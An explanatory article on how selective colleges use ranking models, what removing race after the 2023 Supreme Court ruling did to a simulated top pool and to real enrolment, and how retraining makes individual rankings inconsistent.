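# Fairness in admissions algorithms: group representation and the consistent ranking of individuals

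## How do colleges use algorithms to rank applicants?

Selective colleges in the United States admit a small share of applicants, and their staff have roughly three months each winter to choose them. Some of these colleges plan the reading with a ranking model, a statistical model that uses the college's past admissions decisions to score and rank new applications. Staff can then start with the highest-ranked ones. Until June 2023, such a model could use an applicant's race along with grades, courses and essays. The Supreme Court then ended this, and colleges had to remove race from any model that used it. Removing race can change how many applicants from each racial group rank near the top, which individuals rank there, and how consistently they do.

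### Why colleges turned to ranking models

College applications have increased for more than a decade. In *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit* (2024), Lee, Harvey and colleagues attributed part of the interest in ranking models to this growth, citing federal counts of 9.6 million applications in 2014 and 13.1 million in 2022. The Common Application, or Common App, is an online form that about a thousand colleges share, and students sent 9.4 million first-year applications through it in the 2025–26 season, 5 percent more than the year before. Applications to a single college can grow much faster. UVA Magazine, in *Total first-year applications to UVA surge to 82,089* (2026), reported that the University of Virginia's total was two and a half times the 32,377 it received in 2016 and 27 percent higher than the year before.

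Many selective colleges practise holistic review, in which readers weigh grades, activities, essays, recommendation letters and personal background together, so each application takes time. Lee, Harvey and colleagues studied an unnamed, highly selective, engineering-focused university where a seasonal reader goes through each application and a permanent staff member then reads it again. In the 2022–23 data they collected, Harvard received 61,221 applications and made 1,984 offers, with only three months between its January 1 deadline and its April 1 decisions.

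Admissions offices that cannot read every application at once need to choose a reading order, and many used to base it on scores from the SAT and ACT, the two national entrance tests. The COVID-19 pandemic disrupted the tests, and many colleges went test-optional, letting applicants decide whether to send a score. Among colleges on the Common App, the share that required scores fell from 55 percent in 2019 to 4 percent in 2023, and the share of applicants who sent one fell from 76 to 45 percent. Some colleges do require scores, including Caltech, which required the SAT or ACT from its fall 2026 applicants. Virginia Tech remains test-optional for students entering through fall 2028, according to its Common App page.

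At the university in the 2024 study, 92 percent of applicants sent test scores in the last cycle before the change, and an average of 67 percent did so afterwards, which left a third of the pool with no obvious place in a ranking by test score. The admissions office replaced that ranking with scores from a model. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), a study conducted with the same university, describes the aim as a signal that did not depend on tests and would help reviewers divide their attention without overlooking strong applicants.

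### From past decisions to a top pool

To study the effect of policy changes, Lee, Harvey and colleagues built a ranking model that closely followed how the university prepared its own data. They used 59,833 applications from four admissions cycles, along with the university's decision on each. They trained the model on the 44,293 applications from the first three cycles and treated the 15,540 from 2022–23 as a new pool. An admissions office is in the same position every winter, when it has complete records of earlier years and new applications to sort.

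Each application had 302 raw features, such as test scores, coursework, parents' education, intended major, and race and ethnicity. The researchers left out names, contact details, and uploaded files, including transcripts and recommendation letters. They turned text into numbers by counting words and pairs of words, giving more weight to those that few applicants used. When a number was missing, they filled in a value and added a flag, so a missing test score also became a feature.

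The model was a gradient-boosted decision tree. A decision tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions about an application's features to assign it a number. Gradient boosting builds many small trees in sequence, fitting each one to the errors of the earlier ones. The model then adds up the trees' results and converts the sum into a probability.

That number is a predicted probability of admission. It estimates how likely the university would have been to admit someone with a similar application in the training years, not how well the person would do in class. The researchers counted anyone the university had admitted, outright or conditionally, as a success. Such a model therefore reproduces the habits of past reviewers, including their mistakes. Lee, Harvey and colleagues concede that their approach treats the old decisions as correct, although some rejected applicants may also have had merit.

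The exact probability is more precise than everyday use requires. Sorting the applicants by probability and dividing them into ten equal groups gives deciles, from Decile 1 with the lowest probabilities to Decile 10 with the highest. Deciles 9 and 10 are the top pool, the 20 percent of applicants whom the office wants to review first. In the 2022–23 cycle, the top pool had about 3,100 people, roughly four for every applicant the university accepted. Two applicants with nearly the same probability can fall on opposite sides of the cutoff for the top pool.

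According to Lee, Alvero and colleagues, the university's reviewers saw each applicant's decile next to the application during the 2021–22 cycle. They could use it to choose what to read early or to catch a file that might otherwise get little attention. Admissions staff made the final decisions based on essays, letters and institutional priorities that the model did not capture. No applicant advanced or was eliminated on the score alone, so a place in the top pool did not guarantee admission.

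The order of reading could still matter because places are limited. After conversations with the admissions office, Lee, Harvey and colleagues assume that reviewers add good candidates to the class as they come across them. There are more good candidates than places (Cornell, for example, admitted 5,168 applicants in the 2022–23 data and had 7,729 on its waitlist), so the class may be full before anyone reaches an equally good application further down the list. The assumption is reasonable, but the researchers could not measure the size of the effect. Lee, Alvero and colleagues also found, in an experiment at the same university during the 2021–22 cycle, that which score was displayed made little difference to admission.

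### Systems in use

The University of Texas at Austin used a ranking model called GRADE in graduate admissions. Its developers wrote in 2014 that there were too many applications for the traditional process. Reviewers were to confirm the cases with very high or very low scores and spend most of their time on applicants for whom the model's prediction was uncertain. Lee, Harvey and colleagues recount that the university stopped using GRADE in 2020, amid widespread concern that it reinforced historical biases in admissions.

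Other tools score one part of an application but do not rank applicants. Citing contract documents, The Daily Tar Heel reported in *Documents reveal UNC admissions has used AI to review grammar and writing* (2025) that the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill had used an automated grader on application essays since 2019. Virginia Tech (2025) announced its own essay scorer in July 2025, after three years of development and a record 57,622 applications. Two people previously scored each essay there, and a third stepped in if their scores differed by more than four points on a 12-point scale. Under the new system, one person and one AI model score each essay, and a second person steps in if the scores differ by more than two points. According to Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025), the model is used to confirm the human score, and staff make all admissions decisions.

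The attraction is speed. Gecker (2025), in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it*, reported that a human reader at Virginia Tech averages two minutes per essay, while the tool can scan about 250,000 essays in under an hour. Reading that many would take a person more than 8,000 hours. Virginia Tech has since counted 58,052 applications for the class that entered in 2026, another record.

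Caltech uses an AI interviewer that questions applicants on video about research projects they submit. Faculty members review the recordings. The tool helped screen about 10 percent of recent early applicants, the Los Angeles Times reported, and the university planned to expand its use of AI in admissions in 2026.

It is hard to tell how many colleges use a model to rank whole applications. Lee, Alvero and colleagues cite industry surveys in which about half of admissions offices used some kind of AI tool by 2023, but that category includes much more than ranking. Some colleges prefer not to discuss the subject, and an official of the National Association for College Admission Counseling told Gecker that the practice was too new to gauge.

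On September 7, 2026, the House Committee on Education and Workforce asked the Government Accountability Office, which conducts audits and studies for Congress, to study how and how widely colleges use AI in admissions and scholarship decisions, how they check that the outputs are accurate and impartial, and how they deal with applicants' own use of AI. The committee did not single out any college for investigation. Its chairman, Tim Walberg, also mentioned reports that some schools use AI for final decisions or are considering it. Using AI for final decisions would go well beyond the practice that Virginia Tech and the university in the two Lee studies describe.

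### What the Supreme Court decided in 2023

In the 1960s, selective colleges began giving special consideration to Black applicants and members of other minorities they had long excluded or held back, under a policy known as affirmative action. Later court decisions narrowed the policy but let colleges treat race as one factor among many. On June 29, 2023, the Supreme Court ruled in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* and a companion case against the University of North Carolina that both universities' race-conscious admissions programs were unlawful under the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment. Colleges may no longer favour or disfavour an applicant because of race.

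Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote for the majority, focused much of the argument on the individual applicant. He reasoned that because places in a class are limited, giving some applicants an advantage for their race disadvantages the rest. He also argued that a college stereotypes applicants when it expects those of one race to share an outlook. Colleges may still consider what an applicant writes in an essay about how race has affected his or her life, so long as they credit something about that person, such as the determination it took to overcome discrimination. They may not use essays to restore the forbidden system.

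The simplest way for a college to make a ranking model race-blind is to delete the features that record race and retrain it. Lee, Harvey and colleagues deleted 12 features, which covered race, ethnicity and under-represented minority (URM) status. URM is the Common App's category for Black, Latino, American Indian, Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander applicants. They compared the race-blind model with a race-aware model that kept these features but was otherwise identical, so any difference between the two results from the deletion. In their data, the deletion caused a large fall in the URM share of the top pool.

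Deleting race from the data may not settle every legal question. The race-blind model still imitates decisions made when affirmative action was lawful, and Lee, Harvey and colleagues point out that training on them could arguably violate the ruling because it carries the old policy forward. They therefore also tried models that predict whether the university admitted or waitlisted an applicant, because affirmative action may have had less influence on the waitlist. Essays are another difficulty, because a model that only counted words would have no sound way to separate what the Court permits from what it forbids, while a human reader can tell an account of personal hardship from a passing mention of ancestry.

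Colleges must also expect federal officials to examine the results. Harmeet Dhillon, who had just resigned as head of the Justice Department's civil rights division, said in November 2026 that she had opened more than 100 investigations into universities and that dozens of them were sending in data every quarter. The division was exploring using AI to analyse the data, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former DOJ Civil Rights Chief Says Division Exploring AI Use* (2026).

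### Two levels of fairness

A group fairness check compares groups of applicants by their selection rates, their shares of the top pool or their average scores. Much of the research on admissions also compares groups, including two large 2023 studies cited by Lee, Harvey and colleagues. Grossman and colleagues found that selective colleges were less likely to admit Asian students than white students with comparable test scores, grades and activities. Chetty and colleagues found that the most selective private colleges favored children from the richest 1 percent of families. Such findings concern totals and averages, and a group's selection rate would stay the same if two of its members traded places.

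Individual consistency is whether the same applicant would reach the top pool again if the office retrained the model, that is, fit it again on a slightly different sample of past applications. Several models are often about equally accurate overall but rank individuals differently, which is called model multiplicity. An applicant's position can then depend on which model the office happens to use.

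A college might have ten applicants, five from group A and five from group B, and review the top four first. Its model selects A1, A2, B1 and B2. After the model is retrained, it selects A1, A3, B1 and B4. Each group has two of the four places both times, so a group fairness check shows no difference. But A2 and B2 have lost their places to A3 and B4, although nobody's application has changed.

Consistent ranking of individuals and fair group representation do not guarantee each other. A fixed rule that sorts applicants by test score produces the same list every time, even if one group gets very few places. A lottery gives each group its proportional share of places on average, but each draw produces a new list of names.

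## What happens to the groups at the top when race is removed from the ranking?

In the 2022–23 applicant pool, removing race from the ranking model cut the under-represented minority (URM) share of the top pool from 53 to 20 percent. Lee, Harvey and colleagues found that the top pool's academic merit barely changed by their measures, and they concluded that the ruling would make the top pool less diverse without making it stronger. The loss of diversity is clear in their data, but whether merit stayed the same depends on how it is measured. Enrolment at selective colleges has so far changed less, on average, than the simulated top pool did.

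### Deleting features from the model

The researchers compared four versions of the model, all trained on the three earlier cycles and tested on the 2022–23 pool. All the applications came from the regular-decision round, so they may not represent everyone the university admitted.

Two of the versions were the race-aware and race-blind models. A third left out only the applicant's intended major, which matters at an engineering-focused university because popular subjects such as computer science have limited space. Major does not directly mark a disadvantaged group, so the researchers used this version to estimate how much the top pool changes when any important feature is removed. The last version left out 29 features that applicants cannot control, including race, sex, citizenship, socioeconomic status, parents' education and type of school.

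For comparison, they also built a simple ranking without machine learning. It sorted applicants by the most advanced mathematics course they had taken, then by SAT or ACT percentile, and put those without a score last at each course level. They did not recommend it for real use. Only 38 percent of public high schools where at least three-quarters of students are Black or Hispanic offer calculus, compared with 50 percent of public high schools nationally.

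The table gives the percentage of each top pool in each of four categories. First-generation applicants are the first in their family to attend college, and low-income applicants are those who received an application fee waiver.

| | URM | Low-income | First-generation | Admitted or waitlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race-aware model | 53 | 31 | 27 | 47 |
| Race-blind model | 20 | 26 | 26 | 49 |
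| Without intended major | 52 | 32 | 29 | 46 |
| Without uncontrollable features | 15 | 16 | 11 | 46 |
| All applicants | 16 | 32 | 20 | 21 |

The race-aware top pool resembled the group the university had admitted, which was 51 percent URM. These shares imply that the university admitted about 16 percent of URM applicants and 3 percent of all others in this round. Race therefore strongly predicted the decisions that the model was trained to reproduce.

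Removing race from the ranking cut the share of underrepresented minority (URM) applicants in the top pool from 53 to 20 percent, or by about 1,000 people in a pool of about 3,100. A URM applicant's chance of making the top pool fell from roughly two in three to one in four, while everyone else's rose from about 11 to 19 percent. Removing the intended major had almost no effect on the URM share.

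Even when the model ranked applicants without race, the top pool had a slightly higher URM share than the applicant pool. Other features probably carried some information about race, which would have helped the model reproduce race-conscious decisions without using race directly. When the researchers also removed family background and other features applicants can't control, the URM share fell to 15 percent, just below the share among all applicants.

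The share of low-income applicants also fell when race was removed, probably because many of them also belong to racial groups whose share fell. The model still had all its information about their circumstances. The first-generation share fell by only about one percentage point, which was barely statistically significant. Both shares fell much further when all the uncontrollable features were removed.

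These results do not depend on defining the top pool as the highest 20 percent. The researchers moved the cutoff through every decile, and the race-blind model always selected a smaller URM share until the pool included everyone, though the gap narrowed as the pool grew. The one reversal was that removing race raised the first-generation share when the top pool was only the highest tenth.

The researchers also repeated the comparison with models trained to predict admission or a place on the waitlist. The race-aware top pool had fewer URM, low-income and first-generation applicants than in the original comparison, and slightly higher test scores. Removing race still lowered the URM and low-income shares but did not meaningfully change the first-generation share.

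### Did academic merit stay the same?

No application contains a direct measure of academic merit, so the researchers used two proxies. The first was the share of the top pool that the university had admitted or waitlisted. This share rose from 47 to 49 percent when race was removed, but was only 37 percent under the simple ranking by mathematics course and test score. The second was the average test percentile among applicants who sent scores. It rose from 97.0 to 97.8, which the researchers describe as roughly the difference between 1480 and 1490 out of 1600 on the SAT.

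Both gains were statistically significant, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The paper's title, which claims no improvement in merit, therefore overstates its results. The abstract is more careful, stating that merit did not "meaningfully" increase. In a sample of thousands, a significance test can detect differences too small to matter, and the researchers base their conclusion on how small these gains are.

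An average over the whole top pool understates the difference between the applicants who entered it and those they replaced. Because the URM share fell by 33 percentage points, at least a third of the pool must have changed. If exactly a third did, and everyone was equally likely to send scores, the newcomers' average test percentile was about 2.4 points higher than that of the applicants they replaced, or about 30 SAT points by the researchers' conversion. The newcomers were also about 6 percentage points more likely to have been admitted or waitlisted. If more of the pool changed, these differences were smaller.

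Test percentiles also leave little room for improvement near the top. The 98th percentile corresponds to an SAT score of 1500 to 1520, so scores from there to 1600 span only the last two percentile points. A pool could gain many applicants with nearly perfect scores and its average percentile would rise only slightly. Admitted students averaged 98.3, and removing race closed more than half of the gap between the race-aware top pool's average and that figure.

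Missing scores add to the uncertainty. About 32 percent of the 2022–23 applicants sent no scores, and applicants with weak scores have more reason to withhold them. The averages therefore cover only part of each top pool, probably the part with better scores. They can't be used to determine whether the race-blind model selected stronger or weaker applicants among those who sent no scores.

The other proxy avoids missing scores but depends on past decisions, which took race into account. A race-aware model can do well on it partly by predicting whom affirmative action helped. To reduce this problem, the researchers counted waitlisted applicants along with admitted ones. At this university, the two groups together had test scores as high as those of admitted applicants alone, and 21 percent of them were URM, close to the 16 percent in the full pool. The researchers infer that being admitted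 or waitlisted is a good sign of how the office judged an applicant's merit, potentially independent of demographics.

This reply is reasonable but not conclusive. The published shares imply that only about 12 percent of waitlisted applicants were URM, compared with 51 percent of admitted applicants, so the combined group resembles the applicant pool only because two very different shares average out. The office may have first decided who was qualified and then considered race in choosing whom to admit, as the researchers' argument requires. But race may also have helped some applicants reach the waitlist, and the shares alone cannot rule that out.

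Their check with the other training target gives them better support. When the model learned to predict admission or waitlisting, deleting race made no statistically significant difference to either merit proxy, and the URM share still fell. The small gains in the main experiment may therefore be partly due to the choice of training target.

A better test of merit would use an outcome that admissions officers did not decide, such as college grades. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) describes a simulation that compared race-blind and race-aware admission models, with 14 percent of the students admitted under each expected to earn a college grade average below 2.75. Black students made up 7 percent of those admitted under the race-blind model and 19 percent under the race-aware model. The race-blind model was wrong about some applicants because test scores and other high-school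 measures predicted college success differently for Black and white students. It ranked some Black students among the most likely to earn low grades when they were among the least likely.

That result suggests that removing race can make a model worse at finding academic talent. But it comes from different data, and researchers can't simply repeat the exercise at the engineering university, because most applicants were rejected and have no grades there.

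### Estimates for other colleges

Results from a single university, in a round where about half of the admitted applicants were URM, are a weak basis for a national forecast. Sirolly, Ma and Kanoria (2025), in *The Impact of Race-Blind and Test-Optional Admissions on Racial Diversity and Merit*, used self-reported data from more than 650,000 applicants, including their admissions results at over 1,300 colleges. They grouped the colleges into five levels of selectivity and estimated how much race, grades, test scores and other characteristics counted at each level between 2012 and 2020. Then they calculated who would get in if colleges treated every applicant as white.

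At the most selective colleges, which enrol about 3 percent of students, ignoring race reduced the Black share of admitted students by 38 percent and the Hispanic share by 27 percent. The average SAT score of admitted students rose by 10 points. Race had little influence at the less selective colleges where more than three-quarters of students enrol, so ignoring it changed little there. The gain in test scores is close to what Lee, Harvey and colleagues found, but the loss of representation is only about half as large.

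Part of the difference may come from the method. Lee, Harvey and colleagues removed race and refitted the model, which let other features take over some of its role. Sirolly and colleagues kept the importance of every other characteristic unchanged. They also had no data on family income or neighbourhood, so their estimate of racial preferences includes any preference for those characteristics that correlates with race. The applicants in their data chose to report their results, so they may not be typical.

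Estimates based on records from the lawsuits against Harvard and the University of North Carolina (UNC), which contain much more detail about each applicant, show larger effects. Using these records, Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom (2023) estimated that ending racial preferences would reduce the Black share of Harvard's admitted students by 72 percent and the Hispanic share by 51 percent, as Sirolly and colleagues report. At UNC, the estimated reductions were 88 and 60 percent among out-of-state students but 36 and 18 percent among those from North Carolina.

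All of these studies predict a decline at highly selective colleges, but their estimates of its size vary widely. None accounts for how colleges or applicants might change their behaviour in response to the ruling.

### The classes of 2024, 2025 and 2026

The first students to apply under the ruling started college in fall 2024, and early reports showed different results at different colleges. The Black share of new students fell from 11 to 3 percent at Amherst College and from 15 to 9 percent at Brown, according to WBUR (2024). It changed little at Princeton and Yale, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Students return to campus while affirmative action does not. What’s the impact?*

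*College Enrollment Patterns After SFFA v. Harvard* (Bloem, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) linked national data on more than 12 million students who had taken the SAT or related tests to college enrolment records. Nine states had banned racial preferences before 2023, so the researchers used colleges already under a ban as a comparison group. They subtracted the change at these colleges from the change elsewhere, a method called difference-in-differences, to cancel out trends common to both. By this estimate, the URM share of first-year students from the United States fell by 4 to 5 percentage points at highly selective colleges, a relative drop of about 18 percent.

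High-achieving URM students still went to college, but they were up to 10 percentage points less likely to enter a highly selective one than similar students a year earlier. More of them went to less selective colleges, where graduation rates and later earnings are lower.

Snider (2026), in *The Impact of the 2023 Students for Fair Admissions v Harvard Decision*, compared more selective with less selective colleges in federal enrolment data from 2018 to 2024. At highly selective private colleges, the Black share of first-year students fell by 1.8 percentage points, nearly a third, and the Hispanic share by 1.7 points, about 15 percent. Snider warns that a simple before-and-after comparison would be biased, and she adjusted for the fact that the racial make-up of the two sets of colleges was already changing at different rates before the ruling. Students who move from more selective to less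 selective colleges still weaken her comparison, because they change both sides of it.

The changes also varied widely between colleges, which the averages don't show. The Hechinger Report counted roughly 8,200 Black first-year students at 85 highly selective universities, 18 percent fewer than in 2023. At 17 of those universities, the number fell by at least 40 percent.

The lower shares persisted in the class that entered in 2025. Of the 27 elite colleges covered in Bloomberg's *College Diversity Drops Again as Trump Ramps Up Scrutiny* (2026), 25 had a smaller Black share of first-year students than in 2023, and 21 had a smaller Hispanic share. In *Black enrollment is waning at many elite colleges after affirmative action ban* (2025), Binkley found a similar pattern at 20 selective colleges. At some of them, only 2 percent of first-year students were Black.

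Results for 2026 are available only from individual colleges so far. At Harvard, the Black share fell for a third year in a row, as Muir (2026) reported in *Black Enrollment Falls for Third Straight Year, Asian Enrollment Rises*. It was 18 percent in 2023, 14 percent in 2024, 11.5 percent in 2025 and 9.3 percent in 2026. The Asian American share rose from 37 percent in 2024 to 43.2 percent in 2026. In the latest year, the Black share fell from 12 to 10 percent at Yale and from 7 to 5 percent at Duke, according to The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Black First-Year Enrollment Is Down at Duke University* (2026).

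Princeton's Black share, by contrast, fell to 5 percent in 2025 but recovered in 2026, to 8.4 percent by Muir's account or 8.9 percent according to *Black Freshman Enrollment Falls at Harvard and Yale* (Cane, 2026). Columbia's share rose slightly, to 13 percent, but The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Recent Declines in Black First-Year Enrollments at Highly Selective Colleges and Universities* reports that it was 20 percent in 2023.

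Small changes in these figures are hard to interpret because not all colleges calculate the percentages the same way. Since 2024, Harvard has based its percentages only on students who report their race. Nine percent of the 2026 class did not report it, so the 9.3 percent figure corresponds to about 8.5 percent of the whole class.

### Why enrolment can differ from the simulation

An 18 percent fall in the URM share of new students is much smaller than the 62 percent fall in the simulated top pool, but the two figures describe different stages of admission. After the model ranks applicants, human reviewers choose whom to admit, and admitted students decide where to enrol. The starting shares also differ. The estimate by Bloem and colleagues implies that URM students made up about a quarter of new students at highly selective colleges before the ruling, less than half their share of the race-aware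 top pool.

The simulation also changed only the model. Lee, Harvey and colleagues described the race-blind model as a minimal modification and expected that real results might differ from its results, because colleges could put more weight on characteristics they may still consider, such as family income.

There are some signs that colleges have done this, but no clear evidence of a broad shift toward poorer applicants. Bloem and colleagues found that the share of new students from lower-income neighbourhoods rose by about 1 percentage point at highly selective colleges in 2024. Princeton University's *Princeton welcomes Class of 2030 that reflects continuing commitment to socio-economic diversity* (2026) reports one of the largest numbers of lower-income first-year students in the university's history, in the same year that its Black share recovered. Snider used a different measure, the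 share of students with Pell Grants, the main federal grants for low-income students, and found that it fell by 1 percentage point at highly selective private colleges.

State law barred the University of California, Los Angeles, from using racial preferences in admissions. In 2006, after protests over low enrolment of underrepresented minorities, the university switched to holistic review. *The Academic Consequences of Affirmative Action Bans Combined with Diversity Targets* found that the change raised these groups' share of admitted students by about 3 percentage points, but that it mainly affected which applicants the university admitted within each racial and ethnic group.

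Colleges can also change their rules on test scores. *Test-Optional Admissions* (2023) analyses a theoretical college that wants to enrol more URM students than the public would prefer. The college requires scores if it may consider race, but a ban on doing so can lead it to ignore scores altogether. In the simulation by Sirolly and colleagues, making tests optional everywhere would recover only a little of the lost representation, with the Black share at the most selective colleges falling by 34 percent instead of 38.

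Harvard, by contrast, required test scores again for the class that entered in 2025. The Black share of its entering class fell from 14 to 11.5 percent that year. The ruling and the test requirement may both have contributed, but we cannot separate their effects from the enrolment figures alone.

Applicants also adapt. They can describe in essays how race has affected their lives, or decide that a college is no longer worth applying to. After California banned racial preferences in 1996, fewer URM students applied to University of California campuses, according to research that Bloem and colleagues review. A model that ranks a fixed set of applicants would not capture such a decline.

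At the selective institutions covered by Higher Education Today's *New Data Highlights Demographic Shifts in College Admissions Prior to Enrollment*, however, Black students' share of applicants rose slightly in the first year after the 2023 ruling, from 8.3 to 8.7 percent, while their share of admitted students fell. More applicants of all backgrounds also declined to state their race, which makes changes in every group's share harder to measure.

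The ranking model will also change if a college keeps training it on recent decisions. Lee, Harvey and colleagues trained their model on decisions from before the ruling, but each new cycle adds decisions made under the ruling, which reflect any new preferences the college has adopted. A race-blind model trained on those decisions could select a top pool with a URM share above or below 20 percent.

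## How reliably does the same applicant reach the top?

When Lee, Harvey and colleagues retrained their race-aware model 1,000 times, only 9 percent of applicants reached the top pool almost every time, although the pool has room for 20 percent. Another 31 percent reached it after some retrainings but not others. Each retraining used a different sample of past applications, while the applications being ranked and the admissions policy stayed the same.

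### Equally accurate models

Model multiplicity arises because any ranking model makes mistakes, and another model can be just as accurate while making different ones. If two models each classify 90 percent of applicants correctly and their mistakes never coincide, they disagree about 20 percent of applicants, and their accuracy gives a college no reason to prefer either. The university had admitted or waitlisted only 47 percent of the race-aware top pool, so a model could replace hundreds of the other applicants in that pool without lowering that figure.

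The statistician Leo Breiman described the problem in 2001 as the Rashomon effect. The name comes from a 1950 Akira Kurosawa film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime (Singh and Castillo, 2026, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*). Researchers make the idea precise by choosing a tolerance and collecting every model of a given type whose error rate is within that tolerance of the best model's. If the best model is wrong 10 percent of the time and the tolerance is 1 percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong at most 11 percent of the time.

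Accuracy can stay nearly constant while many individual results change. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, trained neural networks on nine chemistry datasets and gave each network a different random sample of the same training data. Depending on the dataset, two networks differed in accuracy by an average of 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points but classified 8.0 to 21.8 percent of the molecules differently. Their top-ten lists were even less stable. Of all the molecules on either network's list, only 3 to 56 percent were on both. The largest of these datasets had 4,658 training examples, about a tenth as many as the admissions data, so the effects could be smaller for a college.

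### A thousand retrained models

Ideally, a researcher would test the model on several independent sets of past applications, but a college has only one. The bootstrap, a standard statistical method, creates substitutes by drawing applications from that set at random with replacement, so the same application can be drawn more than once.

Lee, Harvey and colleagues trained 1,000 models, each on a different bootstrap sample of the university's 44,293 training applications. Each sample consisted of 44,293 random draws with replacement, so some applications appeared more than once and others not at all. The chance that a particular application is never drawn is (1 − 1/44,293)^44,293, or about 37 percent, so each sample contained about 28,000 different applications, 63 percent of the original set. They used each model to rank the same 15,540 new applicants and recorded who was in the top 20 percent.

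The method estimates how much the ranking would change if the college had happened to receive a different set of past applications from the same kinds of people. This differs from what happens each winter, when an admissions office adds a new year of decisions. The office keeps most or all of its old records, whereas any two bootstrap samples share only about 40 percent of the original ones. The new year can also bring changes in applicants and policy that resampling old records would not capture.

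### Self-consistency

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, proposed a way to measure how far retrained models agree about one person. Self-consistency is the probability that two models from the same training process, each trained on a different sample, give that person the same result. For a place in the top pool, the formula is:

sc = 1 − 2 × M₀ × M₁ / (M × (M − 1))

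M is the number of retrained models, M₁ is the number that place the applicant in the top pool, and M₀ is the number that do not. The formula compares all M × (M − 1) / 2 pairs of models. Two models disagree when only one of them places the applicant in the top pool, which happens in M₀ × M₁ pairs. The applicant's arbitrariness is the share of pairs that disagree, or M₀ × M₁ divided by M × (M − 1) / 2, and self-consistency is 1 minus arbitrariness.

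If 975 of 1,000 models place an applicant in the top pool and 25 do not, the numerator is 2 × 25 × 975 = 48,750 and the denominator is 1,000 × 999 = 999,000. The fraction is about 0.049, so self-consistency is about 0.95. Self-consistency would be the same if 975 models left the applicant out and 25 did not, so Lee, Harvey and colleagues report separately who is consistently in the top pool and who is consistently out of it.

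If the models split evenly, the top of the fraction is 2 × 500 × 500 = 500,000 and self-consistency is about 0.5. That is the lowest possible value for one applicant, because even two coin flips agree half the time.

### What Cooper and colleagues found

Cooper and colleagues illustrated the measure with two people from COMPAS, a dataset that researchers use to predict whether people in the US criminal justice system will reoffend. They trained 100 models on different samples of the data. All 100 predicted that the first person would reoffend, but they split over the second, whose prediction was effectively random. Any one of these models alone would have given a definite answer about both people.

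The researchers then trained several million models of five types on data about crime, credit, income and mortgages. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, about half of the people in the COMPAS test data had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter were close to 0.5. Predictions were more consistent for Old Adult, an older census dataset used to predict income, where most people scored above 0.9. The models were less consistent for men than women in Old Adult, and about equally inconsistent for white and non-white people in COMPAS.

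The inconsistent predictions were also more often wrong. In Old Adult, the error rate was close to 40 percent among people with a self-consistency below 0.75 and 8 percent among everyone else. Low self-consistency can therefore identify people about whom the data contain little useful information.

On nearly every dataset, the groups had similar error rates once the researchers combined the models' votes and withheld the inconsistent predictions. They concluded that people who study a single model can mistake chance variation for unfairness. However, withholding predictions leaves some people without a result, including almost half of those in COMPAS at a threshold of 0.75. The conclusion is also about error rates, not who gets selected, so it does not cast doubt on the fall in the under-represented minority share of the top pool.

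### Nine percent reliably at the top

Lee, Harvey and colleagues counted an applicant's result as reliable if self-consistency was at least 0.95, which required at least 975 of the 1,000 models to agree. Because every model fills the same 3,108 places, the paper's percentages also show roughly who holds those places in an average ranking.

| | Share of applicants | Number of applicants | Places in an average top pool |
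|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably top | 9% | about 1,400 | 1,360 to 1,400 |
| Uncertain | 31% | about 4,800 | 1,480 to 1,740 |
| Reliably not top | 60% | about 9,300 | 230 at most |

The reliably top applicants fill about 1,400 places. Most of the other 1,700 go to the about 4,800 uncertain applicants, who reach the top pool about one time in three on average. A few places can go to applicants who are reliably not top, since each of them may reach the top pool in up to 25 of the 1,000 rankings.

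Even a perfectly consistent model would place only 20 percent of applicants in the top pool, so the 9 percent who reliably reach it fill a little under half of the available places. All 1,000 models gave the same result for 31 percent of applicants, which is by coincidence also the share whose results were uncertain.

### The threshold and the cutoff

The 0.95 threshold is strict. An applicant whom 900 of the 1,000 models place in the top pool has a self-consistency of 0.82 and counts as uncertain. Cooper and colleagues used a threshold of 0.75 in their examples, which requires about 85 percent of the models to agree, so the same applicant would count as reliably top. A lower threshold would therefore raise the 9 percent figure. But at every threshold, Lee, Harvey and colleagues found less consistency among applicants usually in the top pool than among those usually outside it.

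Part of that difference comes from the sizes of the two groups. Whenever one applicant enters the top pool, another has to leave. Since there are 3,108 applicants above the cutoff and 12,432 below it, the same number of changes affects four times as large a share of the top pool as of the group below.

The size of the pool also limits how low average self-consistency can fall. In a lottery for the top 20 percent, each applicant has a 0.2 chance of getting in, so two draws give an applicant the same result with probability 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. No method of filling the same number of places can have a lower average. A ranking model with an average self-consistency of 0.7 would therefore be barely more consistent than a lottery, even though 0.7 is well above the minimum of 0.5 for a single applicant.

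The cutoff itself creates some of the uncertainty. The university admitted only 5 percent of applicants, so many people near the cutoff probably had low and similar predicted probabilities, and small changes could have reordered them. Self-consistency counts a move between the 79th and 81st percentiles the same as a move between the 40th and 99th, and it misses any movement within the top pool. Lee, Harvey and colleagues did not measure how far applicants moved.

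*Assumption-free stability for ranking problems* (2025) uses a less strict definition of a stable top list, which a list can meet even if a few people near the bottom of it change. Its method aims to ensure that removing one record from the training data does not replace the entire list, and it can return more candidates than planned.

### Other sources of variation

The 1,000 models all predicted admission using the same features and settings, and differed only in their training samples. An office could also fill in missing test scores differently or predict admission and waitlisting together, and either choice might move other applicants across the cutoff. The 31 percent figure does not include this variation.

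Even a model's random starting values can change its prediction for an individual case. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 neural networks to classify medical images such as X-rays and breast ultrasounds, with 50 copies for each combination of dataset and network design. The copies differed only in the random starting values of the last layer. In the main experiments, all but two of the networks were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best in their set. Yet the copies disagreed about 1.2 percent of the images in the most consistent combination and 50 percent in the least consistent. This standard is stricter than the admissions study's, because an image counts as unstable if even one of the 50 copies disagrees, which would still leave a self-consistency of 0.96.

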